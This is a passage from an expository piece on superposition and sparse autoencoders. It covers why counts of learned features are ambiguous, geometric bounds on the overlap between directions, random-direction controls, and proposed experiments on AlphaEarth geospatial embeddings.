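Counting features is harder in a trained model, because nobody knows in advance what they are. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. About 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves roughly 12 million. Some were very specific, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing a feature could change the model's behaviour in the expected way. These results are much better evidence for superposition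 than a list of shared units.

But 12 million is not a count of the features the model uses, because the researchers chose the length of the list and a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into many. For example, a model could represent the day of the year as a position on a circle, which takes only two numbers. A sparse autoencoder could learn 365 directions around that circle, one for each day, although only one quantity, the date, varies. An analyst would need evidence that the model treats these directions separately to count them as 365 features.

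A learned feature can also combine several real ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that this happens when features are often present together, even if they are not correlated. For example, two independent features, each present 90% of the time, occur together 81% of the time.

Overlap between the learned directions is not enough either, because geometry guarantees it. Among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product, ignoring its sign, of at least

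√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))].

Among the 1,024 directions that Benson and colleagues learned from AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, at least two must have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.12 or more. The same minimum applies to 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions.

Errors caused by overlap would be stronger evidence of superposition. In the colour example, the reading for red falls from 1 to 0.5 when green is also present. Perpendicular features do not affect each other in this way, even after a rotation. An analyst could compare inputs that contain one feature, the other, and both, and check whether the readings change by the amount expected from the overlap. AlphaEarth embeddings always have length 1, so even two equally strong perpendicular features would each read 0.71 when present together. The expected change must allow for this.

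Interference also makes it harder to study how a network computes. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard it as a central problem for explaining how a model works in general, not just how it responds to one example.

Any such result should also beat a control with random directions. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The frozen-decoder control for AlphaEarth gave a similar result for specificity. Learned directions were clearly better only at reconstruction, and that advantage could come from many sparse features or from gradual geographical variation.

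Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that when n features are represented in m dimensions along suitable directions, a ReLU decoder can identify almost every random combination of active features if no more than about m/log n are typically active at once. The limit for identifying every combination is closer to √m. For 1,024 features in 64 dimensions, these formulas give about 9 and 8, although unknown constants make both figures very rough. Benson and colleagues' sparse autoencoders used about 16 features per pixel, so a simple decoder might struggle to tell them apart.

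Only some of the features AlphaEarth represents are suited to superposition. Mangroves and glaciers are absent from most places, so features for them could overlap with little interference. Temperature and elevation have values everywhere, and the small networks did not put features that were always present in superposition. If all the features were independent, equally common and equally important, efficient packing would spread the variance evenly across the dimensions and give a participation ratio of 64. Rahman, Barrett and Last found a ratio of 13.3 in the United States. This makes such even packing unlikely there, but rare features could still overlap.

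An experiment could test the effect of crowding by training the same model with 64 and 256 dimensions and keeping everything else the same, including the noise, which Brown and colleagues varied along with the number of dimensions. If crowding causes features to overlap, the overlap should shrink in the larger model, but grassland and shrubland should still share a direction for any property they have in common. Chance collisions would also become rarer with more dimensions, so the experiment would need several training runs with different random starting values. Pairings that changed from run to run would suggest chance, but recurring pairings would be harder to interpret because Elhage and colleagues found that superposition favours certain pairings, depending on which features occur together.
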